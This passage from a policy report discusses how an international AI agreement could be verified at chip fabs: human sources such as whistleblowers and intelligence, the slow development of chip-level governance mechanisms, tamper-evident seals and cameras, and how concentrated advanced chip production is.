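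Evidence can also come from sources other than inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale computing. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) and are the most readily available because they need little new technology. These three work less well when a violation needs few accomplices or the accomplices are loyal. A secret fab would need a large workforce, so somebody might well talk. Falsifying a yield figure at a declared fab might take only a few people, so inspectors are better suited than informants to detecting it.

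Some of the technical alternatives would take years to develop. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms, many of them built into chips, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. Ansari argues that governments should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do, instead of trying to make tampering impossible. Fab inspectors could apply that standard now by sealing mask stores and installing cameras over the test stage.

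Ansari also warns that the time for such measures is limited, because they depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may not last. According to the OECD's figures, companies plan most of their new fabs in the economies that already lead, so the concentration will probably persist for some years at least. If advanced production spread to many more countries, there would be more tier 1 fabs, and an inspectorate might have to choose among them by lottery after all.
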